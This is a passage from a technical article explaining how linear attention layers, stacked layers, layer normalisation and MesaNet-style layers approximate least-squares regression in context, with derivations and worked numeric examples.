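instead of Zβ. With one predictor, new inputs that are twice as large make the predictions four times too large. They present this as sensitivity to distribution shift and as a reason why practical transformers need softmax, several layers and other additions.

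However, the formula describes a layer that takes the new targets as values, as in Goulet Coulombe's mapping, not the layer in the theorem. It also assumes that the old and new datasets share the same β, so the old coefficients would already predict the new targets perfectly. If β changes while P and L stay fixed, the layer in the theorem cannot respond, because the new targets do not enter it.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2023), in *Exploring the Space of Key-Value-Query Models with Intention*, state a theorem that neither an attention model nor a transformer can represent a least-squares fit. The theorem is compatible with Tan and Zhao's result, although it appears to contradict their title, because Tan and Zhao choose parameters to suit a given dataset. Garnelo and Czarnecki treat the keys, values and queries as inputs to a model with separate parameters, so one setting of those parameters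 has to work for every dataset.

Their theorem is about exact representation. Their definition of a transformer leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread, and they argue that this step adds no expressive power. Yet Hagiwara uses it to do the missing division in a small linear-attention transformer with fixed parameters. The first layer subtracts the means of x and y. The second computes the variance of x and its covariance with y, and layer normalisation then divides the covariance by the variance. The result approximates the least-squares line for each new prompt if there is only one predictor and the prompt has many examples.

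Garnelo and Czarnecki instead propose a new kind of layer, which they call Intention. Without its learned transformations of the inputs, it computes

Q(K'K + αI)⁻¹K'V,

where α ≥ 0 is a constant. The layer works out the inverse from whatever keys it receives, so its parameters need not change with the data. When α = 0, it gives the OLS prediction for every dataset in which K'K has an inverse.

### In what sense OLS is a special case

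Ordinary least squares (OLS) is a special case of the Intention layer because one setting of the layer's parameters reproduces OLS on every dataset with an invertible Gram matrix. No single setting of a linear attention layer's parameters does this for all such datasets.

Tan and Zhao prove that, for each dataset, their layer can compute the fitted regression line. A single linear layer with weights β̂ can also compute that line. Their own layer can just as well compute a ridge regression, or a line that someone drew by eye, because a suitable P exists for any coefficients. The forum post *gradient descent in activation space* makes a similar complaint about von Oswald and colleagues' match between linear attention and one step of gradient descent. Any linear transformation can be written as a linear transformer, so the equivalence is "almost a given" for any linear procedure.

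Goulet Coulombe's mapping preserves more of how OLS learns from data, because the targets enter as values and only X determines the parameters. With Ω = S⁻¹, the same layer gives the OLS prediction for any targets and any new input, as long as the training inputs stay the same. A statistician could reuse the layer every year to predict rents from the latest rents of the same flats, if their recorded characteristics had not changed. A prompt that describes different flats would need a different Ω.

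Goulet Coulombe states that the identity is not a claim about language models and notes that the inverse Gram matrix is specific to one sample, whereas a transformer learns W_Q and W_K across many tasks. The paper also limits the regression interpretation to a single simplified attention module, taking the vectors it receives from the rest of the network as given.

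## What one attention layer with fixed weights computes

### One gradient step

A linear attention layer with fixed weights cannot run least squares on every prompt, but it can take one step towards the solution. Gradient descent starts from some coefficients, finds the direction in which the squared error rises fastest, and moves them the opposite way. For the N pairs in a prompt, take the error to be

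L(β) = (1/2N) Σ_i (x_i'β − y_i)².

Its gradient is (1/N) Σ_i (x_i'β − y_i)x_i, which equals −X'y/N at β = 0. A step of size η from zero therefore gives the coefficients (η/N)X'y and the prediction

ŷ* = (η/N) Σ_i (x_i'x*) y_i.

Apart from the constant η/N, this is linear attention with raw inner products as weights.

In the earlier two-point example (inputs 1 and 2, targets 2 and 3), one such step gave exactly the OLS coefficient of 1.6 because η/N was 0.2, which is 1/S for those inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 instead, S is 10, and the same step gives twice the OLS coefficient. With several predictors, usually no step size gives the OLS coefficients in one step, even for a single prompt, because OLS multiplies X'y by S⁻¹, which stretches some directions more than others, while η/N stretches them all equally.

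### Building the step into a layer

The formula takes its keys from the inputs and its values from the targets, but in self-attention both come from the same tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues give explicit weights for tokens that contain both an input and its target, e_i = (x_i, y_i). Their construction also works when the step starts from nonzero coefficients β_0.

W_Q and W_K keep the input part of each token and erase the target part, so the score between tokens i and j is x_i'x_j. W_V erases the input part and replaces the target with the residual x_i'β_0 − y_i, the error that the starting coefficients make on example i. The layer multiplies the weighted sum of these residuals by η/N and adds it to the token. The target entry of token j therefore changes by

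(η/N) Σ_i (x_i'x_j)(x_i'β_0 − y_i) = −x_j'Δβ,

where Δβ is the change that a gradient step would make to the coefficients. The new input enters as the token (x*, −x*'β_0). After the layer, its last entry is −x*'(β_0 + Δβ), and reversing the sign gives the prediction.

In the two-point example with β_0 = 1, both residuals are −1. The new input 3 has inner products of 3 and 6 with the training inputs, so its last entry moves from −3 to −3 − 0.2 × 9 = −4.8, and the prediction is 4.8, as before. The layer also lowers the stored targets from 2 and 3 to 1.4 and 1.8. On these reduced targets, the starting coefficient of 1 has errors of −0.4 and 0.2, the same errors that the updated coefficient of 1.6 has on the original targets. Because the layer changes the data instead of the coefficient, another layer can take the next step from the updated tokens.

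β_0 is part of W_V, so it is the same for every prompt. A nonzero β_0 helps if the coefficients in the training prompts cluster around some typical value. In rent data, for instance, a larger floor area nearly always means a higher rent, so a positive starting coefficient would be sensible. If β_0 is nonzero, however, the new input's token must not supply a key and a value, because its value, 2x*'β_0, would distort the sum. When β_0 = 0, that value is zero and adds nothing to the sum.

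### One matrix for every prompt

With more general query and key matrices, the layer's prediction becomes

ŷ* = x*'G(X'y/N),

where G is a fixed p × p matrix. In the earlier notation, the similarity matrix is Ω = G/N. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, show that this is a step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent has G = ηI.

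For a prompt with an invertible Gram matrix, the ideal preconditioner is (S/N)⁻¹, which makes the single step produce the OLS solution. This is Newton's method, and it needs a new matrix for each prompt. G is fixed, so it can only reflect what the prompts have in common. If every prompt draws its inputs from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ, then S/N varies around Λ across prompts, and Λ⁻¹ is a natural first guess for G.

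No choice of G stops the layer's implied coefficients from varying with S. If the targets are noiseless, so that y = Xw for some coefficients w, the implied coefficients are G(S/N)w, which change with S even when w stays the same.

### Deriving the best fixed matrix

The best G is the one with the smallest average error over all the prompts. Suppose the targets are noiseless, the inputs (including x*) come from the normal distribution N(0, Λ), and each prompt has its own coefficients w from N(0, I). Write A = S/N. The prediction error is then x*'(GA − I)w. Squaring it and averaging over w and x* gives

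E tr[Λ(GA − I)(GA − I)'] = tr[Λ(G E[A²] G' − GΛ − ΛG' + I)],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right-hand side uses the fact that A averages to Λ.

The remaining unknown is E[A²]. Since A is an average over N examples, A² contains N² products of the form x_i x_i'x_j x_j'. The N(N − 1) products of two different examples each average to Λ². The N products of an example with itself average to 2Λ² + (tr Λ)Λ, a standard result for normal variables. Together they give

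E[A²] = (1 + 1/N)Λ² + (tr Λ/N)Λ.

Setting the derivative of the average error with respect to G to zero yields G E[A²] = Λ, and so

G = [(1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I]⁻¹.

For long prompts this approaches Λ⁻¹. For short ones it is smaller, which pulls the predictions towards zero.

Take ten uncorrelated predictors with variance one and ten examples per prompt, so Λ = I and p = N = 10. The formula gives G = I/2.1, a plain gradient step of size 0.48. Substituting this back into the average error leaves 1 − 1/2.1, or about 52%, of the target variance unexplained. Exact least squares leaves none, because ten noiseless equations determine ten coefficients. More generally, when Λ = I the unexplained share is

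(p + 1)/(N + p + 1),

so with ten predictors it takes 99 examples to reduce it to 10% and 1,089 to reduce it to 1%.

The shrinkage reduces the layer's error. If the layer used Λ⁻¹ = I in the ten-example case, its average squared error would be 110% of the target variance, which is worse than always predicting zero. With so few examples, S/N is often far from Λ, so a full-sized step overshoots badly in some directions.

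Ahn and colleagues interpret the trace term as a regulariser that matters more when prompts are short and the inputs have high variance. It resembles the penalty in ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to S to keep the coefficients small. But the targets here contain no noise, and the term compensates for chance variation in the inputs.

The trace term affects low-variance predictors most. Suppose there are two independent predictors with variances 1 and 0.01, and ten examples per prompt. On average, the layer recovers 83% of the first coefficient but only 9% of the second. With 1,000 examples per prompt, it recovers 99.8% and 91%. Underestimating the second coefficient adds little to the average error, since the second predictor accounts for only about 1% of the variance of the targets, but predictions would be poor for queries with extreme values of that predictor.

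### The optimum and the path to it

The derivation assumed that the layer's prediction has the form x*'G(X'y/N). A full self-attention layer has other parameters, some of which would let the prediction depend on the squares of the targets. Ahn and colleagues prove that, even when all of these parameters are free, setting them to zero and using the G above gives a global minimum of the expected error. They do not prove that training reaches this minimum. That is not obvious, because the layer's output depends on products of its parameters, which makes the loss non-convex.

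Zhang and colleagues supply the missing result for an idealised form of training. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over an unlimited supply of prompts. It converges to the same G if the initial weights are small enough, the query-key matrix starts out symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the parameters that mix inputs with targets start at zero, where they then remain. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points to future work.

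Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, add noise to the targets. The best predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. They show that training a single layer amounts to bringing its implied coefficients as close as possible to those of ridge regression. When Λ = I, every global minimum computes one plain gradient step. Like Ahn and colleagues, they characterise the optimum but do not analyse training.

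For general Λ, Mahankali and colleagues find that the optimum is G = ηΛ⁻¹. It has no trace term because they draw the coefficients from N(0, Λ⁻¹) instead of N(0, I), which gives low-variance predictors larger coefficients on average. Each whitened direction then contributes equally to the variance of the targets, and the layer shrinks the coefficients in all these directions by the same factor. In the example with variances 1 and 0.01, and without noise, the layer would recover 77% of each coefficient on average. The best fixed matrix therefore depends on the distributions of both the coefficients and the inputs in the training prompts.

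This result depends less on whether the targets are linear. Mahankali and colleagues also consider targets generated by random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. If Λ = I and the family of functions is unchanged by rotating the inputs or reversing the sign of the output, the optimum is still one gradient step on the linear regression loss, possibly with a different step size, and the layer cannot use the nonlinear structure.

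### Prompts unlike those in training

Because G depends on the length of the training prompts, adding examples at test time helps only up to a point. With Λ = I and p = N = 10, the implied coefficients approach w/2.1 as the test prompt grows, so 27% of the target variance remains unexplained even with infinitely many examples. OLS needs only ten examples to recover w exactly. Zhang and colleagues derive the general error formula, in which one part shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the test prompt and another shrinks only as the training prompts get longer.

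Some other changes do little harm when both training and test prompts are long. The layer can handle coefficients much larger than any in training, and the new input x* can come from a different distribution. If the targets are noisy or nonlinear, the layer's prediction approaches that of the best linear fit. G was fitted to the covariance of the inputs in the prompt, and none of these changes affects that covariance.

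If the predictors' covariance changes from Σ_x in training to Σ_z in a long test prompt, a layer with G = Σ_x⁻¹ recovers the coefficients Σ_x⁻¹Σ_z w instead of w, which is the distortion in Tan and Zhao's formula. Suppose the only predictor is floor area, measured relative to the average, and its variance falls from 1 in training to 0.25 in a prompt about studio flats of similar size. The layer then recovers only a quarter of the true coefficient, however many flats the prompt lists.

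With several predictors, a change in correlation can also make the layer assign an effect to the wrong predictor. Suppose floor area and number of rooms were uncorrelated in training, each with variance one, but have a correlation of 0.9 in the prompt. If rent depends only on area, with a coefficient of 1, the layer estimates coefficients of 1 for area and 0.9 for rooms. For a flat one standard deviation above average on both, it predicts 1.9 instead of 1. If the true coefficients are 1 for area and −1 for rooms, it estimates 0.1 and −0.1 and misses most of the effect. In both cases, each estimated coefficient is the covariance between that predictor and rent, with no correction for the correlation between area and rooms.

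Zhang and colleagues prove that training on prompts with many different covariances does not solve this problem for a single linear layer, because the layer still uses one compromise matrix for every prompt. In their example, the predictors are independent and each prompt draws their variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For long prompts, training converges to G = I/3, so the layer multiplies the coefficient of a predictor with variance λ by λ/3, which is correct only when λ = 3. On average, the layer leaves a third of the target variance unexplained, even though the test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

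### When training prompts are limited

The results so far assume an unlimited supply of training prompts. With a limited supply, fitting G is itself a linear regression. The prediction x*'G(X'y/N) is linear in the p² entries of G, so each prompt acts as one training example with p² predictors, each the product of an entry of x* and an entry of X'y/N. When p = 10, G has 100 unknown entries, and fewer than 100 prompts cannot determine them all.

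Bai and Huang's *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses this linearity to solve the entire course of training for a finite number of prompts. Their layer has p(p + 1) weights, because they keep p parameters that the optimum above sets to zero, and training includes a ridge penalty. With ten predictors, 100 examples per prompt and ten training prompts, the layer memorises its training prompts, and the training error falls almost to zero while the error on new prompts rises. With 100 training prompts, the error on new prompts falls throughout training.

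They also find that longer prompts reduce the test error for a given number of prompts, and that more predictors require more prompts. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) had earlier analysed the change from memorising to generalising in the limit of very many predictors, where the change is sharp.

The regression problems in the training prompts may also have something in common. Suppose there are ten predictors, but the coefficients always lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. Rents in different cities might, for instance, differ only in the price of space and the premium for a central location, each of which affects several recorded predictors. Repeating the earlier derivation for Λ = I, with coefficients spread evenly over the subspace, gives

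G = P_r / (1 + (r + 1)/N),

where P_r is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. The layer computes X'y/N and discards the part that cannot belong to any of the regressions it was trained for. With r = 2 and ten examples per prompt, the unexplained share of the target variance falls from 52% to 23%. The price is that the layer fails on other problems. If the coefficients can point in any of the ten directions, the specialised layer leaves 94% unexplained.

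Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study how a layer learns this projection from finite training data. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, and their simulations agree closely with its predictions. When the training prompts are long and plentiful, performance changes sharply when the number of distinct coefficient vectors in training reaches r. Fewer than r vectors cannot span the subspace. For example, training on five distinct vectors from a ten-dimensional subspace leaves at least half of the target variance unexplained on new problems of the same kind. With more than r vectors, the layer does as well on new problems from the subspace as on those it was trained on.

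Takanami and colleagues also compared ordinary training with an idealised version in which every training prompt is infinitely long, so that X'y/N gives the coefficients exactly. When the coefficients lay in a subspace, the layer trained on infinitely long prompts did worse on new prompts of ordinary length than the layer trained the ordinary way.

The exact coefficients never leave the subspace, so training doesn't determine how G acts outside it, and the entries of G that act there keep their random initial values. In a prompt of ordinary length, X'y/N has a random component outside the subspace, which these entries turn into prediction errors. Finite training prompts contain the same kind of random component, so training on them makes the layer suppress it. Takanami and colleagues show that this acts like a ridge penalty whose strength, like the trace term in the optimal G, is inversely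 proportional to the length of the training prompts.

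## How deeper or modified layers approach the full least-squares answer

Linear attention computes products and sums, but not the division needed to find S⁻¹ for each new prompt. A transformer can approximate the inverse with more layers, use the division in layer normalisation, or include a layer designed to solve the regression.

### Repeating the gradient step

In a stack of layers that each take one gradient step, with A = S/N, every layer changes the implied coefficients to

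β_{k+1} = β_k + η(X'y/N − Aβ_k).

Starting from β_0 = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives

β_k = η[I + (I − ηA) + ... + (I − ηA)^(k−1)]X'y/N.

The bracket is a geometric series of matrices. The ordinary series 1 + r + r² + ... approaches 1/(1 − r) when r is between −1 and 1. Similarly, η times the bracket approaches A⁻¹ when ηλ is between 0 and 2 for every eigenvalue λ of A. Enough multiplications and additions can therefore approximate A⁻¹ without division.

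The prediction is still a weighted sum of the targets. After two layers, the similarity matrix is (η/N)(2I − ηS/N), which already depends on the inputs in the prompt.

The remaining error is β̂ − β_k = (I − ηA)^k β̂, so in a direction with eigenvalue λ the error shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^k. If η = 1, the estimate is exact after one step in a direction with λ = 1. In a direction with λ = 0.1, 35% of the error remains after 10 steps, and it takes 44 steps to bring it below 1%. A larger η would shrink this error faster, but if η exceeds 2/λ_max, the error in the direction with the largest eigenvalue grows at every step. The number of layers needed is therefore roughly proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

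The same step size also has to work for every prompt. The earlier one-predictor prompts had inputs 1 and 2 (S = 5) and inputs 1 and 3 (S = 10). With η/N = 0.2, the first prompt's coefficient is exact after one layer, but the second's alternates between twice the OLS value and zero without converging. With η/N = 0.1, the second prompt's coefficient is exact after one layer, while the first's takes the values 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 over the first four layers and converges to 1.6.

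When Von Oswald and colleagues applied a single trained layer repeatedly, the step size that was best for one step made the predictions diverge. After they multiplied each update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 repetitions.

### Squaring the error instead

The Newton iteration for matrix inverses is much faster. It starts with a rough guess M_0 for S⁻¹ and improves it by

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_kSM_k.

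To see why this works, let E_k = I − M_kS, which is zero when M_k is the exact inverse. Substituting the update gives

E_{k+1} = I − 2M_kS + M_kSM_kS = E_k².

If M_0 = (η/N)I, the starting point is a single gradient step, and after k iterations the error factor is (1 − ηλ) raised to the power 2^k. For η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the remaining errors are:

| Steps or iterations | Gradient descent | Newton iteration |
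|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 81% | 66% |
| 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 6 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | practically 0 |

Doubling the condition number roughly doubles the number of gradient steps, but from this starting point it adds only about one Newton iteration.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, prove that a transformer with fixed weights can run k of these iterations in k + 8 layers. Three layers set up M_0 and five read out the prediction. In between, each token stores M_kx_i next to x_i. Attention uses x_t as the query and the vectors M_kx_i as both keys and values, so it returns

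Σ_i (x_t'M_kx_i)M_kx_i = M_kSM_kx_t.

Subtracting half of this from M_kx_t and doubling the result gives M_{k+1}x_t. The keys and values contain the current approximation, so each layer multiplies that approximation by itself, and after k Newton iterations the highest power of S is of order 2^k. In plain gradient descent, the keys stay at x_i and each layer adds only one power of S.

The construction uses feed-forward layers and ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, so it is not purely linear attention. A pair of heads can recover the ordinary inner product, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a.

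A stack of linear attention layers can gain some of the same speed by changing the inputs as well as the targets. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained multi-layer linear transformers beat the same number of plain gradient steps, but closely matched a variant they named GD++. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input x, including the new one, by

(I − γS)x,

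where γ is a constant. One attention head can do both, because W_V can keep the input part of a token instead of erasing it.

This transformation makes the OLS prediction easier to reach without changing it, since multiplying all the inputs by an invertible matrix does not change the weights OLS gives the training targets. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones. For example, if S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and γ = 0.5, they become 0.25 and about 0.09, and the condition number falls from 10 to 2.8. The best fixed step size then leaves 47% of the error after the next step, compared with 82% on the original inputs.

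The constant γ has to suit typical values of S. In two-layer networks that repeated the same layer, von Oswald and colleagues recovered values of γ that fell from 0.179 with 10 examples per prompt to 0.029 with 100, as expected when S grows with the number of examples.

The changed inputs also feed into the next layer's Gram matrix, so the powers of S increase quickly. In the similarity matrix, plain gradient descent reaches the first power of S after two layers and the second after three, while GD++ reaches the third after two layers and the twelfth after three. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and others (2024) later showed that a variant of gradient descent can imitate the Newton iteration by implicitly approximating the inverse.

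### Do stacked linear layers collapse into one?

Goulet Coulombe argues that depth adds nothing to linear attention, which seems to contradict all of this. In the argument, each layer forms its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's output:

X_1 = XΩ_1(X'X), X_2 = X_1Ω_2(X_1'X_1).

With any number of layers, the output is X times some p × p matrix. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change only the matrix. If a final linear layer turns the output into predictions, they have the form Xβ for some β, so they cannot fit the training targets better than OLS does. A second least-squares layer does not change the result, because S⁻¹SS⁻¹ = S⁻¹.

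The argument holds for one dataset at a time. The p × p matrix is fixed across the rows of X, but it contains X'X, so it changes with the dataset even if Ω_1 and Ω_2 do not.

The two one-predictor prompts show what depth adds. A single layer computes the coefficient aX'y for some constant a, which can be exact for only one of them. Two layers with step constants a_1 and a_2 compute

(a_1 + a_2 − a_1a_2S)X'y.

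With a_1 = 0.2 and a_2 = 0.1, the factor in front of X'y is 0.2 when S = 5 and 0.1 when S = 10. The same weights now give the exact OLS coefficient for both prompts.

With more layers, the prediction for each prompt is still a straight line through the origin, as Goulet Coulombe's argument requires, but the slope can depend on the prompt in a more complicated way. The extra layers are useful to a transformer that must handle many datasets with the same weights, but not to a statistician with one dataset.

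The extra flexibility can make predictions worse on unfamiliar prompts. If S = 30, the factor is −0.3 instead of 1/30, and the two-layer network returns −9 times the OLS coefficient. A single layer with a = 0.1 would return three times the OLS coefficient, which is also wrong but has the right sign.

### Getting the division from layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it can divide one chosen number by another. The vector holds the divisor V as two large entries, V and −V, and the numerator as two tiny entries with opposite signs. The large entries almost entirely determine the standard deviation, so normalisation divides the tiny entries by a multiple of V.

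Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, uses this in a revised version of the two-layer construction mentioned earlier. With one predictor and an intercept, the OLS prediction at input u is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the targets. Each example enters as (1, x_i, y_i) and the new input as (1, u, 0). An embedding turns each of these into four numbers, with x and y multiplied by a tiny constant ε.

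The first layer centres the data. Attention sums the inputs and targets over the examples, normalisation divides the results by a multiple of N to give the means, and the residual connection combines them with the original token. The x and y entries of every token become ε(x − x̄) and ε(y − ȳ).

The second layer has two heads. One produces V and −V, and the other produces a small multiple of C(x − x̄) with both signs. After normalisation, the small entries are ±ε(C/V)(x − x̄). The residual connection adds the negative one to the centred target, giving

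ε[(y − ȳ) − (C/V)(x − x̄)].

For an ordinary example, this is its residual from the fitted line. The new input has y = 0, so its entry is −ε times the prediction ŷ, and an output weight of −1/ε recovers ŷ.

In the three-point example, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the targets are 1, 2 and 4, and the new input is 4. Then x̄ = 2, ȳ = 7/3, V = 2/3 and C = 1. Ignoring tiny corrections to the large entries, the new input's token goes through these stages:

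| Stage | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 4ε | 0 | √2 |
| After the first layer | 1 + √2 | 2ε | −(7/3)ε | about 0 |
| Second layer, attention output | 2/3 | √2ε | −√2ε | −2/3 |
| The same, normalised | √2 | 3ε | −3ε | −√2 |
| After the second layer | 1 + 2√2 | 5ε | −(16/3)ε | −√2 |

Multiplying the third entry by −1/ε gives 16/3, the OLS prediction.

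The division is only approximate because the small entries also contribute slightly to the standard deviation. With ε = 0.01, the network would return about 5.32 instead of 5.33. Shrinking ε reduces the error but requires some extremely large weights to undo the scaling, which may be hard for an optimiser to find.

Hagiwara's earlier version needed a long prompt because its sums included the new input. In the three-point example, it would compute the mean input as (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 10/3 instead of 2. The later version adds a mask that removes the new input from the keys and values, so it also works for short prompts.

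For comparison, Hagiwara ran gradient descent on the slope, with the means already supplied, for prompts with 50 examples. With the best step size tested, the average squared error relative to OLS was 0.043 after one step and 0.00006 after four. The most accurate of ten trained two-layer networks with normalisation had about the same error on these prompts as four gradient steps.

With several predictors, one division is not enough to invert S. But if S⁻¹ is already known, adding one more example with input x requires only one further division, by the Sherman–Morrison formula:

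(S + xx')⁻¹ = S⁻¹ − S⁻¹xx'S⁻¹ / (1 + x'S⁻¹x).

Hagiwara writes that Akyürek and colleagues had already used layer normalisation to carry out one such update for ridge regression. A full regression built this way would need one update per example, so the network's depth would have to grow with the number of examples in the prompt.

### Sequence layers as regression solvers

The third option is to change the layer. Garnelo and Czarnecki's Intention layer computes the inverse from its own keys, as described earlier. The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and co-authors proposed in 2023, does the same for text, where a model can use only the tokens it has read so far. At each position, the layer fits a linear map from the keys to the values up to that point and applies it to the current query.

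*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) places these layers in a common framework with linear attention and several newer alternatives. It treats a sequence layer as a memory that should return the value v_i when given the key k_i. Building this memory from the tokens in the prompt means regressing values on keys. The designer chooses how much weight each key-value pair gets in the squared error, which class of functions to fit, and which fitting algorithm to use.

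An Intention layer, or mesa-layer, fits a linear function to the key-value pairs by solving the least-squares problem exactly, with every pair weighted equally. Replacing the Gram matrix of the keys with the identity turns this layer into linear attention, so linear attention recalls stored values exactly only when the keys are perpendicular and have length one. DeltaNet also fits a linear function, but it takes one gradient step per token, on the error for the newest pair only.

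Suppose a layer reads the key (1, 0) with value 1 and then the key (0.8, 0.6) with value 0. If it then receives each key as a query, it returns:

| Layer | Query (1, 0), correct value 1 | Query (0.8, 0.6), correct value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 0.8 |
| DeltaNet, step size 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Least squares | 1 | 0 |

Because the two keys overlap, linear attention mixes part of the first key's value into the output for the second. DeltaNet corrects this error but makes the value it stored for the first key less accurate. Least squares recovers both values.

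The inverse also keeps the output stable as the text gets longer. If every pair appears twice, the output of linear attention doubles, but the least-squares output stays the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why linear attention is unstable to train without some other normalisation.

Solving a regression problem exactly is of little use if it is the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues simulated a sequence of 256 steps whose dynamics changed a quarter of the way through. Least squares with equal weights on all past pairs still had a high error long after the change, because it was still fitting the old data. Text also changes from one passage to the next, so many recent layers multiply the weight of older pairs by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1 at every token.

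The original mesa-layer updated its inverse one token at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which becomes numerically unstable with forgetting. It also could not process the tokens of a training text in parallel. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at 400 million parameters, the original layer was about ten times slower to train than the new version and had about 23% worse perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

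Their version computes

G_t(H_t + Λ)⁻¹q_t,

where G_t is the sum of the products v_ik_i' up to position t, H_t is the Gram matrix of the keys, and Λ is a ridge penalty. Forget gates reduce the weight of older tokens in both sums. The layer first solves (H_t + Λ)q = q_t for a new query q, then applies ordinary linear attention to it. As in one of the OLS mappings described earlier, the whole inverse goes into the query.

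The layer solves for q with the conjugate gradient method, which uses H_t only in products with vectors. Each product has the form Σ_i k_i(k_i'z), which is itself a linear attention operation, so existing parallel code can compute it. With zero iterations, the query is unchanged and the layer reduces to linear attention with forget gates. More iterations bring the layer closer to the exact regression, much as extra layers do in a transformer.

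Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that combines information across tokens. The MesaNet used 30 iterations. Selected results are:

| Layer | Perplexity on government reports | Recall from the text | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 9.99 | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 40.5% | 7.9% |
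| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Softmax attention | 9.69 | 52.3% | 7.0% |

The comparison between MesaNet and gated linear attention comes closest to isolating the effect of the solver. MesaNet improves perplexity by about 2% and recall by about two percentage points, which is modest given that its layer needs many times more arithmetic operations. The gains may be small because the keys and values come from trained projections, which can partly compensate for a crude solver by keeping the keys from overlapping too much.

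Softmax attention is still much better at recall because it keeps every earlier token, whereas a MesaNet layer compresses the text into matrices of fixed size. Keys in these models have 128 entries, so a linear map on them can match arbitrary values for at most 128 linearly independent keys, and the training texts were 2,048 tokens long. MesaNet predicted tokens better than the softmax transformer from early in a text until past the 512th token, but worse later on.

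Some queries need fewer than 30 iterations. When von Oswald and colleagues let the solver stop at a set error tolerance, the average fell to about nine with no loss of performance. In each layer, the condition numbers of one or two heads grew with the length of the text. These heads needed the most iterations, and many of them forgot almost nothing. Atlas, a related design from the same year, fits its regression only to a sliding window of recent tokens and allows the fitted function to be nonlinear.

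## When the design matrix is singular or nearly singular

### What fails without an inverse

The OLS weights depend on S⁻¹, which does not exist if some combination of the predictors is zero for every training example. This happens if a table of flats lists floor area in both square metres and square feet. It always happens when there are more predictors than examples, as at the start of a prompt. In a MesaNet layer with 128 entries per key, the Gram matrix stays singular for at least the first 127 tokens, and the layer's inverse exists only because of the ridge penalty.

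S is singular when some nonzero vector v satisfies Xv = 0. If β minimises the squared error, then so does β + v, because X(β + v) = Xβ. The fitted values are still unique, but the coefficients are not. The two solutions' predictions at a new input x* differ by x*'v. This difference is zero for every such v only if x* is a linear combination of the training inputs. If it is not, least squares allows any prediction at x*.

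Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), with targets 2 and 4. The coefficient vector (1 + c, 1 − c) fits both examples exactly for any number c. The prediction at (3, 3) is always 6, but the prediction at (1, −1) is 2c, which could be any number.

### The smallest-norm solution

The usual repair replaces S⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse S⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone:

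S⁺ = Σ_{λ_j > 0} (1/λ_j) u_j u_j',

where u_j is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_j. The similarity weights become ω_i = x*'S⁺x_i. In the example, every entry of S is 5, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0, and every entry of S⁺ is 1/20.

| New input | Weight on target 2 | Weight on target 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pseudoinverse gives the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, here (1, 1). The zero in the last row results from that convention. The two predictors never differ in the training data, so the data contain no evidence about what happens when they do.

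Choosing the smallest-norm solution is a convention, and its predictions can depend on the predictors' units. When S has an inverse, rescaling a predictor does not change the weights. Here, multiplying the second predictor by 10 turns the new input (1, −1) into (1, −10) and changes its smallest-norm prediction from 0 to about −1.96. The prediction at (3, 3), which lies in the span of the training inputs, is still 6.

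Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero and its steps are small enough. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the coefficients stay in the span of those inputs. A stack of gradient-step layers that starts from zero therefore approaches the pseudoinverse prediction as it gets deeper. If it starts from (1, 0), it approaches the coefficients (1.5, 0.5) and predicts 1 at (1, −1). The starting point determines the part of the coefficients that the data do not, so a transformer that has learned a sensible β_0 from earlier prompts can predict better than one that starts from zero.

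### Fitting every point

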